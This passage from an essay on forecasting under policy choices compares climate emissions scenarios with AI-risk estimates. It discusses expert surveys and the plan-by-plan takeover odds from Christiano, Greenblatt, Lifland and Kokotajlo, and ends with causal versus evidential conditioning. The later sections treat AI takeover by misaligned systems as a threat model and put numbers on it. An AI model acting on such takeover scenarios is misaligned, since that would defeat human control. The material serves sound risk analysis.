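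The Paris question is ambiguous. Ho and colleagues describe it as assuming that countries implement the policies agreed in Paris, but the wording shown to participants asked for "a realistic trajectory" given the current status of climate policies. An expert who expected governments to break their promises could have given a higher number under that wording than under Ho and colleagues' description. Under either reading, the study gives probabilities of emissions given a policy, but not the probability of the policy itself.

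Frances Moore and colleagues made policy part of the model in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (2022). In their simulations, people's opinions respond to the changing climate and to each other's views. Those opinions affect policy, which affects emissions and therefore the climate. The researchers used past data to rule out some assumptions, then ran the model 100,000 times, varying the rest. The results fell into five clusters, with warming by 2100 ranging from 1.8°C to 3.6°C above the level of 1880–1910. The share of runs in a cluster is only as reliable a probability as the assumptions behind it, but unlike a fixed scenario, the model includes the effect of voters' fear of climate change on the outcome.

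*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), the newest of the three studies, puts probabilities on policy itself and compares the results of two methods. The first starts with the carbon taxes that economists recommend and adjusts them because governments have long done much less than economists advise. The second doesn't use those recommendations. It uses today's price of permits to emit carbon, and assumes that the world is very unlikely to spend more on cutting emissions than it spends on health care, about 8% to 10% of its output. It then chooses the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond these inputs.

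The two methods give similar results. Median warming by 2100 is about 2.75°C, the chance of more than 3°C is about 35% to 40%, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C is a few per cent at most. Halving or almost doubling the permit price makes little difference.

Rebonato and colleagues write partly for investors, who cannot value a company without some idea of how likely strict climate policy is. The method is reasonable for that purpose. But both versions use governments' past reluctance to predict the next 75 years, so a forecast that a government will probably remain reluctant would be of little use to one that wanted to change. An AI version would have a more basic problem, because caution in AI development has no market price.

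### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

Even when experts give no probabilities, a scenario's name can suggest one. Ho and colleagues quote two meanings of "baseline". The IPCC uses it for a scenario in which governments add no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned, while other researchers use it for a middle-of-the-road future in which current trends continue. A scenario that fits the IPCC's meaning can easily be extreme rather than middle-of-the-road.

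The confusion is old. The *Special Report* had no business-as-usual scenario, but Schenk and Lensink found a 2004 book that treated A1FI, its fossil-fuel-intensive scenario, as one. Some of the scenarios' authors had described B2, a much more moderate scenario, as "dynamics-as-usual".

The same thing happened on a larger scale to RCP8.5, a pathway that modellers chose around 2010 to represent very high emissions. It assumed no climate policy and was named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it would produce by 2100. Researchers often compared it with a low-emissions pathway to show how much policy could achieve. Many researchers and journalists called it business as usual, which readers took to mean where the world was heading. Most experts who put probabilities on emissions disagreed. Only three of the 66 in Ho and colleagues' studies had a baseline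 median within the range of its successor, SSP5-8.5, and none went higher.

In April 2026 a team led by Van Vuuren (2026) published the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's next assessment, and dropped the 8.5 level. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote the team's judgement that such high emissions "have become implausible", partly because renewable energy is now so cheap. The new set has no baseline, according to MatthewDahlhausen (2026), in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*. Its scenarios assume less climate policy than today, the same amount or more, and the one that keeps current policy leads to about 2.9°C of warming. The new high scenario is exploratory, as Pielke notes, and isn't meant to show what would happen by default. But the World Climate Research Programme warns, in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, that warming could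 still exceed 4°C by 2100.

Naming scenarios by the policy they assume is a clear improvement. Probabilities are still hard to avoid altogether, because calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgement about its likelihood, which depends partly on what people will do. A scenario that assumes no climate policy cannot be refuted by a world that adopted some, though President Trump responded to the change by posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". Whether the scenario was ever a realistic picture of a world without policy is a separate question.

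Worst-case scenarios have the same problem. In 2002 a small planning office in the Pentagon commissioned one about abrupt climate change, in which Europe and North America cooled sharply by 2020 and shortages drove 400 million people to migrate. The writers acknowledged that the scenario was at the limits of plausibility, but they did not say how unlikely it was. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a London newspaper then claimed to have obtained the study secretly and used it to criticise American climate policy. The officials who commissioned the study knew it described a worst case, but the public had no way to tell it from a forecast.

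### Forecasts that change what they predict

Another reason to treat human choices differently from physical facts is that a published forecast can change what governments do, but it cannot change the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Dessai and Hulme call such reactions to forecasts reflexive and conclude that they are "largely intractable" for prediction.

Economists had studied this long before. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts in the same year, showed that a public prediction can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a legislature will fail to regulate AI, but that a gloomy forecast would alarm voters. If each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the real chance of failure by 0.6 points, then:

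real chance = 90% − 0.6 × published chance

If a forecaster publishes 90%, the forecast will be wrong, because the real chance falls to 36% once people have read it. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 56.25%.

A forecast that stays accurate after people react to it always exists if their reaction varies smoothly with the published figure. It may not exist if they react suddenly. For example, if a legislature will almost certainly act when the published chance of failure is above 50%, and almost certainly won't when it is lower, then predicting either outcome makes the opposite one almost certain. There can also be several accurate forecasts. If companies race when they expect a race and hold back when they expect restraint, a published forecast of either a 20% or an 80% chance of a race might prove correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would help decide whether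 companies race.

*Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that this matters much for global emissions, because the forecast would have to strongly influence its readers, and they would have to strongly influence the whole world's emissions. It is more concerned about scenarios prepared in close consultation with the officials who make climate policy. It also notes that a scenario without a probability can affect behaviour.

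In AI the readers have more influence. A few companies and two governments largely set the pace, and some of the best-known estimates come from people who run those companies or work for them. A prediction that everyone will race could reach every important racer within a day. (A company that forecasts its own conduct has a further problem, since it can simply decide to prove the forecast wrong.)

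Conditional estimates mostly avoid this difficulty. If a forecaster publishes a 27% risk "given that developers race", developers may read it and decide not to race, but that doesn't make the estimate wrong about what would have happened if they had. An all-things-considered estimate also depends on how likely developers are to race, so it becomes outdated if it changes their decision.

### Choosing a policy without weighting the scenarios

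People who have to act may not need a probability for every human choice. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) describe the usual approach, "predict-then-act", in which decision-makers first settle the probabilities and then pick the policy with the best expected result. This works well for well-defined problems but badly under deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. Decision-makers then tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities fit their own values and priorities.

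The alternative starts with the policies. In robust decision making, the version that Robert Lempert helped to develop along with the XLRM scheme, analysts go through roughly these steps:

1. List several policies that the decision-maker could adopt.
2. Use a computer to generate a large number of scenarios, each with different facts and different behaviour by other people.
3. Test every policy in every scenario, and look for one that does acceptably well, compared with the others, across as many as possible.
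4. Find out what the scenarios in which it does badly have in common, and change the policy to protect against them if this is cheap.
5. Ask how likely the remaining bad scenarios would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Probabilities come in only at the last step, and only for the few uncertainties that could change the decision.

In an invented example, a legislature chooses between no new AI rules, a licensing system with safety tests, and a long ban. The table gives the loss from each policy in points, counting both the risk of catastrophe and the harm from delay, so lower numbers are better.

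| | Alignment easy, rivals careful | Alignment easy, rivals fast | Alignment hard, rivals careful | Alignment hard, rivals fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 2 | 6 | 40 | 60 |
| Licensing | 6 | 9 | 15 | 45 |
| Long ban | 30 | 35 | 10 | 50 |

A policy's regret is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss that any policy achieves in the same scenario. Having no new rules is best if alignment is easy, but its regret reaches 30 points if alignment is hard and rivals are careful. The ban's regret reaches 29 points if alignment is easy. Licensing is best in only one of the four scenarios, but its regret never exceeds five points. A cautious legislature could choose licensing without deciding how likely any scenario is.

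A critic might reply that alignment is probably easy. If it is, doing without rules beats licensing by at most four points. If it is hard, licensing wins by at least 15. With h for the probability that alignment is hard, licensing is certain to have the lower expected loss if:

15 × h > 4 × (1 − h), so h > 4/19, or about 21%

The legislature can now ignore the argument about how likely rivals are to go fast, at least when choosing between these two policies. Anyone who puts the chance of hard alignment above 21% should prefer licensing, whatever they expect rivals to do. Lempert and colleagues describe a real study with a similar result. Its recommended climate strategy depended on only two uncertainties, how much damage climate change would do and how variable the climate would become. The analysts could state how likely each would have to be to justify a different strategy.

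The method still relies on judgement, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. A policy can look robust only because the analysts forgot the scenario in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues admit this, and add that analysts' views of what is politically possible will affect which policies they test. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Regret can also be a poor guide to extreme risks. Licensing has no regret if alignment is hard and rivals are fast, because no other policy does better there, but a loss of 45 points might still be intolerable. The legislature would then need to look for a fourth policy, such as an agreement with the rivals.

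### What carries over to AI

AI assessors could copy the IPCC's two steps by stating the risk of catastrophe under several courses of conduct, without assigning probabilities to the conduct. But the link between conduct and harm is harder to estimate for AI than for climate. Climate scientists can check their models against temperature records going back to the 1850s. Even so, the IPCC estimated for decades that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, a range whose top is three times its bottom (IPCC 2007). AI assessors have no record of catastrophes to check their models against. Holden Karnofsky's "minimal-dignity" future describes human conduct fairly closely, and his argument still leaves the risk anywhere up to about 90%.

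Conduct is also harder to measure for AI than for climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so climate modellers can summarise most of what they need to know about people's behaviour in a single number. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing power, but two labs that use the same amount may differ greatly in how they train their models, how well they test them and whether they would stop if a test went badly. An AI scenario therefore has to specify many more assumptions before anyone can attach a probability of harm to it.

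These differences weaken one of the arguments for leaving human choices without probabilities. The IPCC could reasonably say that it knew much more about the atmosphere than about politics in 2100. An AI forecaster can't claim to know much more about alignment than about politics. It is probably easier to predict whether the US Congress will pass a licensing law within two years than whether three years of research would make a superhuman system safe. It would be odd to give a probability that the research would succeed but call the vote in Congress unknowable.

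The argument that readers don't need a probability for a choice they control still holds. A senator voting on that licensing law has little use for the chance that it passes, but an insurer deciding what to charge an AI company needs it. If the assessor leaves out the probability, the insurer will have to guess, as the users of the IPCC's scenarios did.

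## How much do estimates change when the policy is stated?

A senator voting on an AI licensing law needs two estimates of the risk, one with the law and one without it. In a few cases, the same people have estimated the same harm under more than one policy, and their estimates differ a great deal between policies.

### One panel, two scenarios

The largest of these exercises, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. The chart in Scribner's article includes one of the survey's results, 21.5%, with the label "under the current business path".

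The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These harms are much less severe than extinction. The researchers raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

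The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table gives the average estimates for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

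| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

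Estimates for the largest risks tended to fall by the most percentage points. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or a high figure may have further to fall. The last column accounts for the third reason. By that measure, the experts expected mitigations to reduce the risk from competition the most and the risk from the concentration of power the least. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to gain from it.

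The probabilities may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. (Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.) The last column may be more reliable than the two before it, because an expert who doubles both figures for a risk leaves the proportion unchanged. But that column is also biased, because experts who have just rated a risk without mitigations are unlikely to say that "pragmatic" ones would increase it.

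### Which mitigations did the experts imagine?

Saeri and colleagues kept the scenarios short because they worried that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, which they describe as noise in the comparison.

Leaving the policy unstated may be worse than adding random noise to the estimates. Suppose half the panel assumes that companies test their models voluntarily and puts the risk at 17%, while the other half assumes that a licensing agency can block a release and puts it at 7%. The average is 12%, but nobody on the panel expects either policy to produce a 12% risk. A larger panel's average would still describe an unknown mixture of policies. A legislature that relied on the 12% figure would overestimate the risk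 under a licensing bill and underestimate it under voluntary testing.

The word "cost-effective" causes another difficulty. Expensive measures that achieve nothing are not cost-effective, so an expert who took the wording literally had to assume that the measures work and estimate only how well. A government that adopts a measure can't decide whether it will be worth the money.

The baseline also depends on its date, since "existing practices" meant those of September 2025. A year later six companies signed the White House accord, which arguably counts as an additional measure. Anyone who quotes the 21.5% today as the risk on the present path has to judge whether the accord changes enough that the estimate's condition no longer holds.

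The effect of a stated policy also depends on the estimate's deadline. A treaty that postponed superintelligence from 2029 to 2040 would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe before 2030, even if superintelligence were just as dangerous when it arrived. An expert who imagined a slowdown could rightly give a low figure for the next five years and still expect a catastrophe later.

### When a race counts as a risk

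"Competitive dynamics" is an odd entry in a list of risks because the harm it leads to will usually belong under another heading as well. The experts read a definition about developers or states that rush AI systems out for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Any deaths from such a race would come through the harm those systems do. If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone make a biological weapon, an expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons.

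For this reason nobody can add up the 24 figures. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The range of possible answers is very wide. If each risk had a probability of exactly 5% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

If the 24 risks were all descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 5%.

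The survey's 16.6% for competitive dynamics depends on how likely a race is, how much danger a race adds, and how readily experts would blame the race for a disaster with other causes too. Developers were already racing in 2025, so the words "continue their existing practices" almost imply a race.

The mitigation scenario does not specify which measures count as "efforts". An expert who assumed they included an enforced speed limit might think the risk from racing would almost vanish. Another, who assumed better testing while the race continued, might leave the figure at 15%. The fall from 16.6% to 7% may therefore reflect the experts' assumptions about the measures as much as their beliefs about races.

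The same problem is even clearer in "governance failure", another of the 24 risks. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at roughly 14% to 17% under business as usual. In the other scenario, they had to rate the danger of governments failing while assuming that governments make sensible efforts. It would have been clearer to ask how dangerous AI capabilities are if developers race and if they hold back.

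### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his personal estimates of the risk of an AI takeover in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he saw a 10% chance of a takeover within one year. He put the chance within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

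Other reports word the condition differently. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a 50% chance of a disastrous end "if we press ahead as fast as we can". A company that tightened its security while going at full speed would meet that condition but would also be taking a proactive step. The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) includes no condition.

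If the one-year and three-year figures assume the same condition, Christiano expects the annual risk to rise. A steady 10% a year would produce a total risk of only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 25% each.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if AI development doesn't slow down at all. If a takeover in that year requires such a system, a 10% risk of takeover implies roughly a 30% chance of takeover once the system exists. Splitting the estimate is useful because slowing down would mainly lower the one in three, while better alignment and security would mainly lower the 30%.

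Christiano wants AI companies to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, but these figures don't show how much such a pause would lower the risk.

### Estimates for named plans

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated the risk of AI takeover under each of several plans. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E, almost nobody tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt put the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

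That is more than a tenfold difference, but no single reader could choose between the two plans. Governments would carry out Plan A, a company's leaders Plan C, and a few employees Plan D. The plans differ mainly in how many powerful people take the danger seriously, which an employee with a small budget has to treat as a fact about the world rather than a choice.

*AI 2040* addresses only the American government. The AI Futures Project describes the alternatives to its Plan A as "the main ways the US could respond (or not)" to superintelligence. Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures. Each risk below is 100% minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the scenario's authors gave for each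 plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Odds of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified international slowdown, with AI research made public | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: the US slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
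| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: developers race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Extra time explains only part of the differences in risk between the plans. Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet Lifland puts its risk 15 points lower. The amount of safety work also matters. He assumes 200 researcher-years of it under Plan D and a million under Plan A.

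The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. Plan B has a lower takeover risk than Plan C+, but the two have the same chance of a great future. According to the scenario, sabotaging China could lead to war and Plan B could concentrate power, and either could prevent a great future even without misaligned AI. Under Plan A, there is an estimated 30% chance of a future that avoids a takeover but still isn't great.

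### What it means to attempt a plan

A president can propose a slowdown, but other countries have to accept it. In the scenario's version of Plan C, the president spends a year talking to China and other governments. The deal fails because China insists on checking compliance for itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. An attempt at Plan A could therefore end up as Plan C.

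Suppose half of all attempts succeed, with a 28% risk, and the rest turn into Plan C, with a 60% risk. The risk of trying Plan A would be:

0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.44

If Lifland's 28% already allows for failed attempts, the risk under a slowdown that held would be lower than 28%.

This could explain an apparent inconsistency in the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors. Rodriguez and Cox report in their introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview that he sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe given Plan A. But according to Hamamoto, the authors' individual estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, and catastrophe ought to include takeover. The figures would be consistent if the 15% assumes that the world carries out the plan as written, and the higher estimates assume only that it tries to.

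Greenblatt's 7% is lower still, but his Plan A of 2025 gave the world ten years for safety work, whereas Lifland's allows about six years between automated coding and AI that could take over. Because the two versions of Plan A differ, comparing 7% directly with 28% would exaggerate how far the two men disagree.

Lifland's estimates vary with the description of the plan. He put the takeover risk at about 50% for the story told under Plan C, but his median was 60% in the supplement, where he considered various ways of carrying out the plan. A detailed description avoids the Delphi survey's problem, because everyone knows which policy to imagine, but the policy described may be better or worse than the version a government would adopt.

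### Agreement about the slowdown, disagreement about the race

Estimates of takeover risk lie within 11 percentage points of one another for Plan A, the slowdown, but are 45 points apart for Plan D, racing. Greenblatt thinks racing carries a 45% risk of takeover, and Kokotajlo thinks it carries a 90% risk. By Kokotajlo's estimates, the slowdown therefore reduces the risk by at least 60 points, while by Greenblatt's it reduces the risk by at most 26.

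They also differ on Plan C. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover in the scenario's Plan C story at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at about 70%. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is closer to Kokotajlo, calling takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. By Greenblatt's estimates, most of the benefit comes from persuading a leading company to spend its lead on safety, because the slowdown in Plan A would lower the 20% risk by at most one percentage point. (With his earlier estimate of 7% for Plan A, the slowdown would lower it by 13 points.) By Kokotajlo's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 20 points, and moving from Plan C to Plan A lowers it by at least another 40.

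These differences matter to a dispute among people who worry about AI. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts the project's plans into those that work for a global pause and those that prepare to do as well as possible if the race continues. He complains that some campaigners would give up the chance of a competent Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the risk under each plan. Suppose a campaign shifts some probability from Plan D to Plan A, but also angers the careful companies, which shifts some from Plan C to Plan D. On Lifland's figures, each percentage point moved from D to A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points, and each point moved from C to D raises it by 0.15. The campaign therefore lowers the overall risk if it moves fewer than about three points from C to D for every point it moves from D to A. On Greenblatt's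 figures, the limit is about one point, or one and a half with his 2025 estimate for Plan A.

If a campaign adds nothing to the chance of a pause, as Alexander says of some proposals, no estimate of the risk would justify joining it. If it does add something, two people could agree about its political prospects and still disagree about whether to join.

### Averaging over the plans

The law of total probability combines the risks with the odds. The midpoints of the authors' ranges are 9% for Plan A, 11.5% for B, 16.5% for C+, 15% for C and 37.5% for D. They add up to 89.5%, and the rest belongs to other futures. Across the five listed plans, the average risk of takeover is:

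(0.09 × 28% + 0.115 × 50% + 0.165 × 55% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.375 × 75%) ÷ 0.895 = 61%

This average may not match any one author's view, because it combines Lifland's risk estimates with odds from five people. Lifland gives Plan D odds of 25%, the lowest of the five, and using his figure for that plan alone would lower the average to 59%.

The average changes little with the odds assigned to each plan. It is 56% with Plan A's odds at the top of their range and Plan D's at the bottom, and 65% with the reverse. Rodriguez and Cox report slightly higher odds for Plan A, 5% to 20%, and using the midpoint gives an average of 60%.

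Different views about the danger of racing change the average more. If everything else stays the same, using Greenblatt's 45% risk under Plan D lowers the average to 48%, while using Kokotajlo's 90% raises it to 67%.

On Lifland's figures, the risk would be 28% if a president could make Plan A happen, less than half the 61% average. The average stays steady because the authors think a slowdown is unlikely and never put its odds above 15%. A president who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that policy hardly matters.

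Readers may make the opposite mistake with the 75% for Plan D by taking the plan for a prediction. It is a baseline, like the highest emissions scenario in climate research. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, told Axios that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo". Every author who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely plan, but Larsen gave it only 50% and the others gave it between 25% and 30%, so most of them expect something else to happen.

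An indefinite halt to frontier development, which the project calls Plan S, has no row in Lifland's comparison. The authors counted it among the other futures. In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", so the table leaves out a serious rival to Plan A. It would be hard to give Plan S a single risk figure, because the authors expect that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. The risk therefore depends on the year the forecast ends and on what later governments do.

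The overall figure would be 54% if the missing 10.5% of futures carried no risk, and 65% if they all ended in takeover.

### Can anyone check these figures?

A forecast that depends on a plan can be scored only if the plan happens, so most of the figures in Lifland's table will never be tested. If developers race and no takeover follows, that result will favour Greenblatt's forecast over Kokotajlo's, because Greenblatt gave it a 55% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 10%. But a government needs to know how much the risk differs between racing and Plan A, and that result will reveal little about the risk under Plan A.

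The authors' records on other questions are somewhat reassuring. Those Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* include Greenblatt's second place among 413 entries in 2025. But skill at predicting AI progress a year ahead may not carry over to predicting how an untried treaty would affect the behaviour of superintelligence.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The ranking deserves more trust than the percentages, since the six authors agree on it despite large disagreements about how dangerous a race would be. But they are colleagues who chose to write a scenario recommending Plan A, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers would be.

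The Delphi panel, which was larger and more varied, also expected precautions to help, reducing the risks in the table above by about two-fifths to three-fifths. Its experts did not compare particular laws, and they rated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, not of a takeover at any time. Their 12% therefore cannot be used to check Lifland's 28%.

A future survey could easily avoid some of these problems. The researchers could divide the panel at random, describe voluntary testing to one half and licensing to the other, and give both halves the same baseline. Similar answers from the two halves would suggest that experts respond more to the general idea of precautions than to the contents of a policy. If the answers differed a lot, a legislature would have an estimate for a policy it could enact.

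Even then, the estimate for licensing would describe a world that had adopted licensing, and that world might also have more cautious companies and a more worried public than one without licensing.

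## Does risk under a policy show what the policy would do?

A country that licenses AI developers probably differs from one that doesn't in other ways, and some of those differences affect the risk. In an invented example, a country's AI companies are equally likely to be cautious or reckless. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if they are cautious and 20% if they are reckless, and a proposed licensing law would change neither figure. But cautious companies don't fight the law as hard, so it passes half the time if they are cautious and a tenth of the time if they are reckless. Anyone who learns that the law has passed should conclude that the companies are probably cautious and put the risk at 7.5%. If the law fails, they should put the risk at 14.6%, so the law seems to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

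The bias can also make a good policy look harmful. Governments are more likely to agree on an AI treaty once the danger has become obvious, so news that a treaty has passed is evidence of danger. The estimated risk can therefore be higher with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty reduces the risk.

| | Danger is severe | Danger is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a treaty passes | 60% | 10% |
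| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 25% | 2.5% |

The treaty halves the risk in both columns. It passes 25% of the time overall, and in 72% of those cases the danger is severe. When it doesn't pass, the danger is severe in only 16% of cases. Forecasters who condition on the treaty, and then on its absence, should therefore report:

P(C | treaty) = 0.72 × 25% + 0.28 × 2.5% = 18.7%

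P(C | no treaty) = 0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 5% = 12.2%

Now suppose that somebody could impose the treaty, or block it, whatever the danger. Doing so would reveal nothing about the danger, so the chance that it is severe would stay at 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks an intervention of this kind with the word "do":

P(C | do(treaty)) = 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 2.5% = 9.25%

P(C | do(no treaty)) = 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 5% = 18.5%

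In an influence diagram, the intervention erases the arrow from the danger to the treaty and leaves every other arrow alone.

Both pairs of figures are correct. An insurer who reads that the treaty has passed should charge for a risk of 18.7%, while a body that can impose or block the treaty should compare 9.25% with 18.5%. The pairs differ only because the forecasters don't yet know what governments will know when they decide. If everyone already knew that the danger was severe, they would learn nothing new from the treaty's passing, and both methods would give 25% with the treaty and 50% without it.

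### Conditional forecasts

The same thing can happen when researchers ask forecasters about real policies. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two questions about American deaths from COVID-19, one assuming a government mask mandate and one assuming no mandate. A forecaster who is sure that a mandate saves lives might still predict more deaths with it, because governments are most likely to mandate masks when many people are dying.

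Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to suppose that the government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else staying the same in the short run. The timing matters because a forecaster in March 2020 who considers what a mask mandate would do in March 2021 has to imagine every way the pandemic might have gone by then. If the mandate is immediate, the forecaster can ignore politics and think only about how well masks work.

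In August 2020, two teams of people with excellent forecasting records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. Nobody could learn how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, so each forecaster earned a bonus for coming close to the other team's median forecast. In a separate experiment, on questions whose answers could be checked, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded for accuracy. The forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and thought a federal mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 of them.

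The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they could have made the same mistakes. As they had forecast, later studies found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little. Those studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had thought the best single measure. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. Some of the later studies looked for links between measures and deaths, and such links can mislead in the same way as the treaty figures. The forecasters' baseline was almost 100,000 deaths too low, an error more than twice as large as the effect they expected from any policy, though it need not carry over to the estimated effects of the policies.

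A baseline can also hide some of a policy's effect. Karger and colleagues compared each policy with the world as forecasters expected it to go, which might include the policy's later adoption. In the treaty example, the all-things-considered risk is 13.8%, because there is a 25% chance that the treaty will pass anyway. Imposing the treaty lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points from that baseline, but by 9.25 points compared with blocking it. Karger and colleagues note that a fuller version would add a third question about what happens if the government doesn't adopt the policy immediately.

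### Conditional question trees

Some conditional forecasts are meant only to find good warning signs. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Each participant named events that might happen at successive dates and estimated how likely extinction would be after each one. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

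They then measured each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change his or her estimate of the chance of extinction. A question about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Eight superforecasters rated some of the questions, and those about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

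McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, or ask the experts whether they were. One of the questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have spent over $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that sought power. A "yes" would be a bad sign. But a law that stopped developers from spending that much on disabling an AI would guarantee a "no" and make everyone less safe.

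A policy can also work very well even when a question about it has almost no value of information. Suppose the treaty passes 27% of the time when the danger is mild, instead of 10%. The risk is then about 13.5% whether or not it passes, because its passage is also evidence of greater danger, which offsets the treaty's benefit. Learning whether it passed would hardly change anyone's estimate, yet imposing it would still halve the risk. In the study, a question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13% of the maximum possible value, against 6.34% for one about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual. That low score doesn't show that restricting computing power would be useless.

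The scores are also rough because there were few raters. Forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, rating an event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone.

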